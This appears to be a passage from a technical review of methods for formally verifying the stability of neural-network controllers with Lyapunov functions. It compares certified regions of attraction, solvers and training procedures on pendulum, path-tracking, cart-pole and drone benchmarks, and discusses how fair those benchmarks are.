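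If V is convex, the verifier doesn't have to work out where the next state lands. V equals the largest of its affine functions at every state, so the verifier can require the inequality for every j on all of piece i. The positivity check remains co-NP-complete in discrete time because it doesn't involve the plant.

### What is lost without a formula

If the plant is available only as a black-box simulator, bound propagation cannot be applied to it, because the method computes bounds one operation at a time and the simulator's operations are hidden. A proof then again requires an assumption about the plant, such as a bound on its Lipschitz constant.

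With measured data, the verifier can work on a fitted model. To carry the proof over to the true plant, Wei and colleagues need a proven bound ε(x) on the model's error. The condition to verify is then

∇V(x)·f̂(x, π(x)) + ‖∇V(x)‖ ε(x) < 0,

where f̂ gives the model's rates. The guarantee is certain if ε is a hard bound, and holds with high probability if ε does. Wei and colleagues leave the task of finding such a bound to system identification.

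Some disturbances don't vanish at the equilibrium. In their pendulum experiment, Wei and colleagues omit friction and an oscillating torque of up to 0.1 Nm from the nominal model and treat both as disturbances. They verify that V decreases outside a ball of radius 0.3 around the upright position, which proves that the pendulum ends up near upright but not that it comes to rest there.

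## Which methods certify larger regions, and at what cost?

The size of a certified region depends on the verifier, the controller, the Lyapunov function V, the box and the rule for choosing a sublevel set. Most published comparisons change several of these at once.

### The 2023 baselines

Wu and colleagues compared their mixed-integer method with four others. Two are classical: a quadratic V from the linear-quadratic regulator and a polynomial V from sum-of-squares programming. The other two, Neural Lyapunov Control (Chang and colleagues, 2019) and Zhou and colleagues' method for unknown plants, learn a neural V and a linear controller in continuous time. The solver dReal checked all four. Each learning method was run ten times with different random seeds, and a failed run counted as a region of size 0.

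The table also gives each region's share of the set on which the method had to prove the decrease.

| System | Method | Set checked | Average region | Share | Successful runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Mixed-integer | Box, half-width 12 | 61 | 11% | 10 of 10 | 8 s |
| Pendulum | Linear-quadratic regulator | Box, half-width 5.8 | 14 | 10% | One solution | Under 1 s |
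| Pendulum | Sum-of-squares | Box, half-width 1.7 | 6 | 52% | One solution | Under 1 s |
| Pendulum | Chang and colleagues | Disc, radius 6 | 13 | 11% | 2 of 10 | 519 s |
| Pendulum | Zhou and colleagues | Disc, radius 4 | 1 | 2% | 3 of 10 | 821 s |
| Path tracking | Mixed-integer | Box, half-width 3 | 8 to 9 | 22 to 25% | 10 of 10 | 10 to 14 s |
| Path tracking | Linear-quadratic regulator | Box, half-width 0.7 | 1.0 | 52% | One solution | Under 1 s |
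| Path tracking | Sum-of-squares | Box, half-width 0.8 | 1.8 | 70% | One solution | Under 1 s |
| Path tracking | Chang and colleagues | Disc, radius 1.5 | 1.4 | 20% | 8 of 10 | 151 s |
| Path tracking | Zhou and colleagues | Disc, radius 0.8 | 0.1 | 5% | 1 of 10 | 925 s |

On the pendulum, the mixed-integer method and the regulator certified about the same share of their boxes. The mixed-integer region is four times as large because its box is four times as large. On path tracking, the classical methods certified a larger share of much smaller boxes.

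Chang and colleagues' method averaged 13 because eight of its ten runs failed and the other two gave regions of about 65 each. Its successful runs therefore matched the mixed-integer method in region size, but it succeeded less often and took far longer. Without a torque limit, all ten of its runs succeeded, taking 28 s on average, with an average region of 11.

None of the four baselines certified the cart with a pole or the planar drone. The regions reported for the mixed-integer method had average volumes of 0.021 for the cart and 0.011 for the drone. These are 0.13% and 0.017% of the boxes of half-width 1, which have volumes of 16 and 64. The cart's region has the same volume as a box of half-width 0.19, not much wider than the hole of half-width 0.1 that the verifier leaves out. The drone's figure isn't a valid certificate because of the coding error that Yang and colleagues found.

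Some of the baselines' failures were timeouts. For the regulator on the cart, dReal found a counterexample in a box of half-width 0.16, then reached its two-hour limit on a box of half-width 0.15. A proof at 0.15 would still have certified only a small region, since no ellipsoid in that box has a volume above 0.0025. On the drone, dReal timed out on a box of half-width 0.4, which can hold an ellipsoid with a volume of up to 0.021. A faster solver might therefore have certified a larger region there than the 0.011 reported for the mixed-integer method.

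### What the solver contributed

Wu and colleagues also ran their own training procedure with dReal in place of every mixed-integer programme.

| System | Time with MILP | Time with dReal | Region with MILP | Region with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 8.1 s | 6.0 s | 61 | 57 |
| Path tracking, controller started from the regulator | 9.8 s | 421 s | 8 | 4, with 6 of 10 runs successful |
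| Path tracking, controller started from reinforcement learning | 14 s | 600 s limit | 9 | None |
| Cart with a pole | 0.9 h | Over 2 h | 0.021 | None |

On the pendulum, dReal was no slower than the mixed-integer verifier and the regions were nearly the same, so the choice of verifier can't explain the advantage over the baselines there. The training procedure probably explains more of it. When the MILP replaced the gradient search for counterexamples, the average region fell to 42 and two of the ten runs failed. On path tracking, the same change resulted in an average region of 1.1, and only one of ten runs succeeded.

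The mixed-integer programme matters on harder systems such as the cart, where dReal did not finish within the time limit even with the better training procedure.

### Six forms of V under one verifier

Ledesma Martin and Pauli varied V while keeping the verifier and the controller's architecture fixed. Their five neural forms of V have between 321 and 342 trainable parameters, and every controller has 177. Training first fits the controller to a linear-quadratic regulator, then fits V to that controller, and finally adjusts both together. Each form of V had five runs of at most 15 minutes, and failed runs again count as 0.

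The expanded region in the table comes from a further step, explained below. The times include it.

| System | Form of V | Region in the training box | Expanded region | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Structured network | 132 ± 11 | 821 | 259 s |
| Pendulum | Quadratic | 60 ± 0 | 324 | 159 s |
| Pendulum | Convex network plus 1-norm | 50 ± 18 | 256 | 239 s |
| Pendulum | Plain ReLU network | 40 ± 16 | 194 | 243 s |
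| Pendulum | Convex network plus squared norm | 34 ± 22 | 212 | 359 s |
| Pendulum | ReLU network, positive by design | 25 ± 24 | 112 | 274 s |
| Path tracking | Structured network | 13.6 ± 0.9 | 24 | 156 s |
| Path tracking | Quadratic | 12.1 ± 0 | 56 | 73 s |
| Path tracking | Plain ReLU network | 9.8 ± 3.6 | 16 | 135 s |
| Path tracking | Convex network plus squared norm | 9.3 ± 2.9 | 16 | 156 s |
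| Path tracking | Convex network plus 1-norm | 8.7 ± 3.0 | 13 | 107 s |
| Path tracking | ReLU network, positive by design | 7.4 ± 3.6 | 9 | 141 s |

The only failed run was on the pendulum, with the convex network plus squared norm. With five runs each, the structured network's lead on the pendulum is clear, but the differences among the other networks are mostly within the spread between runs.

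Making V positive by design didn't help by itself. The last form in each half of the table is positive by design, but it did worse on average than the plain network, which needs a separate positivity check. It also needed more rounds of training and verification on the pendulum, an average of 9.4 compared with 5.4.

The quadratic V gives the same region in all five runs because training changes only the controller. For a quadratic V, the shell rule returns the largest ellipse of the given shape that fits in the box, regardless of the controller. The area of 60 depends on the choice of the matrix P, whereas a circle of radius 12 would have an area of 452. A rounder ellipse would cover more, provided V still decreased throughout the box.

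### Why the structured network does well

In the structured network, called a Polyak-Łojasiewicz network (PLNet), V is half the squared distance between G(x) and G(0). G is a network that changes distances by a factor between μ and ν. It alternates two kinds of layer. One rotates or reflects the state and shifts it, which preserves distances. The other adds the output of a ReLU network to a multiple of the input, with weights restricted to keep the factor within these limits.

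These limits guarantee a minimum size for the certified region. V is at least μ²d²/2 outside a box of half-width d and at most μ²d²/2 within a distance μd/ν of the equilibrium, so once the decrease holds on the box, the shell rule certifies at least the disc of radius μd/ν. In the main experiments μ is 0.5 and ν is 2, so on the pendulum's box this disc has radius 3 and area 28. A plain ReLU network has no such minimum, because a single dip in V near the edge of the box can shrink the region to almost nothing.

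Ledesma Martin and Pauli varied ν on the pendulum with μ fixed at 0.5, using one run for each value and no time limit:

| ν | Guaranteed area | Region in the training box | Expanded region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | 262 | 1,511 |
| 2 | 28 | 147 | 558 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 97 | 494 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 84 | 464 |
| 16 | 0.4 | 64 | 232 |

On path tracking, ν = 1 also gave the largest region, 15.3, but the others varied between 10.4 and 12.8 without a clear trend.

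The limits can't be made arbitrarily tight. If ν equals μ, V is a multiple of θ² + ω², which increases under the linear controller when the pendulum starts at rest at θ = 1. Training would then have to find a controller that makes that function decrease everywhere in the box. The pendulum run with ν = 1 already needed three rounds of training and verification, while the other runs needed one.

### Growing the box after training

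The expansion procedure starts with a controller and V already verified on the training box and checks the ring just outside that box. If V decreases on the whole ring, the procedure adds the ring to the box and checks the next one. It stops at the first failure or at a preset half-width, which is 30 for the pendulum and 9 for path tracking. The shell rule then picks a new sublevel set for the larger box. The networks stay the same throughout, and the process took about two minutes on the pendulum.

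The sizes of the pendulum's expanded regions partly reflect the preset limit. The reported averages and spreads imply that four of the five runs reached this limit, a half-width of 30, with both the structured network and the quadratic V. It is unknown how much farther those runs could have expanded.

On path tracking, however, the quadratic V certified a larger region than the structured network. Its boxes grew to half-widths between 5 and 7, while the structured network's averaged 4. At a half-width of 4, the quadratic V would certify an area of about 21, slightly less than the structured network's average of 24, so its advantage comes from decreasing along trajectories farther from the equilibrium. Ledesma Martin and Pauli suggest that the quadratic V generalises better beyond the training region. This is plausible, since a quadratic function keeps the same shape at every distance, while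 training constrains a network only where there are samples.

### How fair are the benchmarks?

The four baselines of 2023 prove stability for the continuous equations, and the mixed-integer method proves it for steps of 0.05 s. Neither proof covers the other system. The continuous problem is, if anything, easier, because the decrease condition for a quadratic V is weaker and trajectories can't jump over the edge of the box. The difference in time model therefore doesn't obviously favour the mixed-integer method. The difference in norms is small, since a disc covers 79% of the area of a box whose half-width equals the disc's radius.

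Li and colleagues found that the published code for Neural Lyapunov Control, one of the baselines, forces the steering input to be zero at the equilibrium. Following a circle requires a nonzero input, so in path tracking the intended equilibrium isn't an equilibrium of the closed loop. If the 2023 comparison used that code unchanged, its path-tracking results for this baseline don't describe a stable controller.

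The pendulum is also an easy test because its torque limit of 6 Nm is 8.15 times the largest gravity torque. In one step, the motor can change the angular velocity by 8 and gravity by at most 0.98. Gravity is the only nonlinear term in the plant, so the benchmark mainly tests how a method handles the torque limit.

The certified area also counts the same physical position several times, because angles from −12 to 12 cover almost four full turns. A pendulum that has turned once and stands upright is treated as 6.28 radians from the equilibrium, so the controller has to turn it back. Areas from different boxes are hard to compare. The expanded region of 821 is larger than the 505 that Shi and colleagues certified, but their entire box has an area of only 576.

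Results vary between training runs by as much as they do between methods. For the 6 Nm pendulum, Yang and colleagues' published model has a region of 239, but when Li and colleagues trained with the same method five times, the average was 71. On path tracking, Shi and colleagues' published model has a larger region than Yang and colleagues' (20.8 against 18.3), but in the repeated runs Shi and colleagues' method averaged 15.3 and Yang and colleagues' averaged 24.1.

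With the torque limit reduced to 0.75 Nm, the repeats of Yang and colleagues' method averaged 217, three times as much as with 6 Nm. The difference must come from training, because a stronger motor can do everything a weaker one can. However, training was less reliable with the weaker motor, succeeding in three of five runs for that method and two of five for Shi and colleagues'. The average of 217 evidently excludes the failed runs, since its reported spread is only 6, whereas the averages in the two studies above count failures as zeros.

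Times from different papers are even harder to compare. With a plain ReLU network, the joint training phase in the 2026 study averaged 93 s on 14 parallel workers, while the whole 2023 method took 8 s without parallel checks. The two studies use similar networks and verifiers but different training schedules.

### Three sources of conservatism

A certified region can be smaller than the true region of attraction because the bounds on f are loose, the form of V is unsuitable, or the rule for choosing a sublevel set is too conservative.

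Loose bounds on f mainly slow verification, because splitting the cells eventually proves any decrease with a clear margin and so certifies the same region as perfect bounds would. They reduce the region only if time runs out or the verifier has to leave out a larger hole. The experiments with dReal fit this pattern. The certified regions were almost equal on the pendulum, and dReal gave no result on the cart.

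The form of V limits the region that can be certified, and faster computation doesn't remove that limit. The six-way comparison is the best evidence for this, although each V had its own retrained controller. Isolating the effect of V's form would require fixing the controller and optimising every V for it, including the matrix P in the quadratic V.

Yang and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the choice of sublevel set. They applied their direct check on the next state to unchanged pendulum and path-tracking networks that they had trained with Wu and colleagues' code. Both certified regions grew and met the edge of the box along whole stretches, while a sublevel set that has to fit inside the box can only touch its edge.

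Larger gains appear when training also targets the direct check. Shi and colleagues measured a region of 53 for a pendulum model from the 2023 method and 505 for one from their own method. On the cart, the regions were 0.037 and 1.35. The controller, V, the training and the rule all differ between these models, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

### Lipschitz bounds against an exact ReLU model

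No published study appears to compare a bare Lipschitz bound on the plant with an exact ReLU model of the same plant. The competition benchmark with a ReLU model of the 2D quadrotor reports the number of rings proved, but no corresponding result for a Lipschitz bound.

The nearest experiment is the double integrator of Schwan and colleagues, where the Lipschitz constant describes the controller's error. The older method they tested can prove convergence to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium if that error stays below 0.167. Sufficiently large networks met this limit, but the exact mixed-integer check also passed some small networks that did not. This shows that a Lipschitz-based test can be much more conservative than an exact one, although the plant is linear and both tests use an exact model of it.

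We can make a small version of the missing comparison on the pendulum, keeping the linear controller and V = 4|θ| + |s|, with s = ω + 1.2θ, for angles from 0.1 to 1. With Lipschitz bounds on the sine alone, the proof needed about 22 cells. The ReLU version replaces the sine with the hand-built ReLU model, whose value for 0.981 sin θ is off by at most 0.019.

V decreases if 0.981 sin θ lies between 0.746θ and 1.226θ. The model's value stays within these limits at every angle from 0.1 to 1, even with 0.019 added or subtracted. The tightest case is θ = 0.1, where the values run from 0.077 to 0.115 and the limits are 0.075 and 0.123. A single programme therefore covers the whole range, with two extra binary variables for the model's two kinks in that range.

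The ReLU and Lipschitz proofs both hold for the true sine and show that the same V decreases on the same states, so they certify the same region. The Lipschitz proof needs about 22 programmes, compared with one for the ReLU proof. Using only a Lipschitz constant for the whole map would require many more, because the verifier would also have to split the angular velocity and the torque. The ReLU model avoids this work only because its error bound comes from the formula for the sine.
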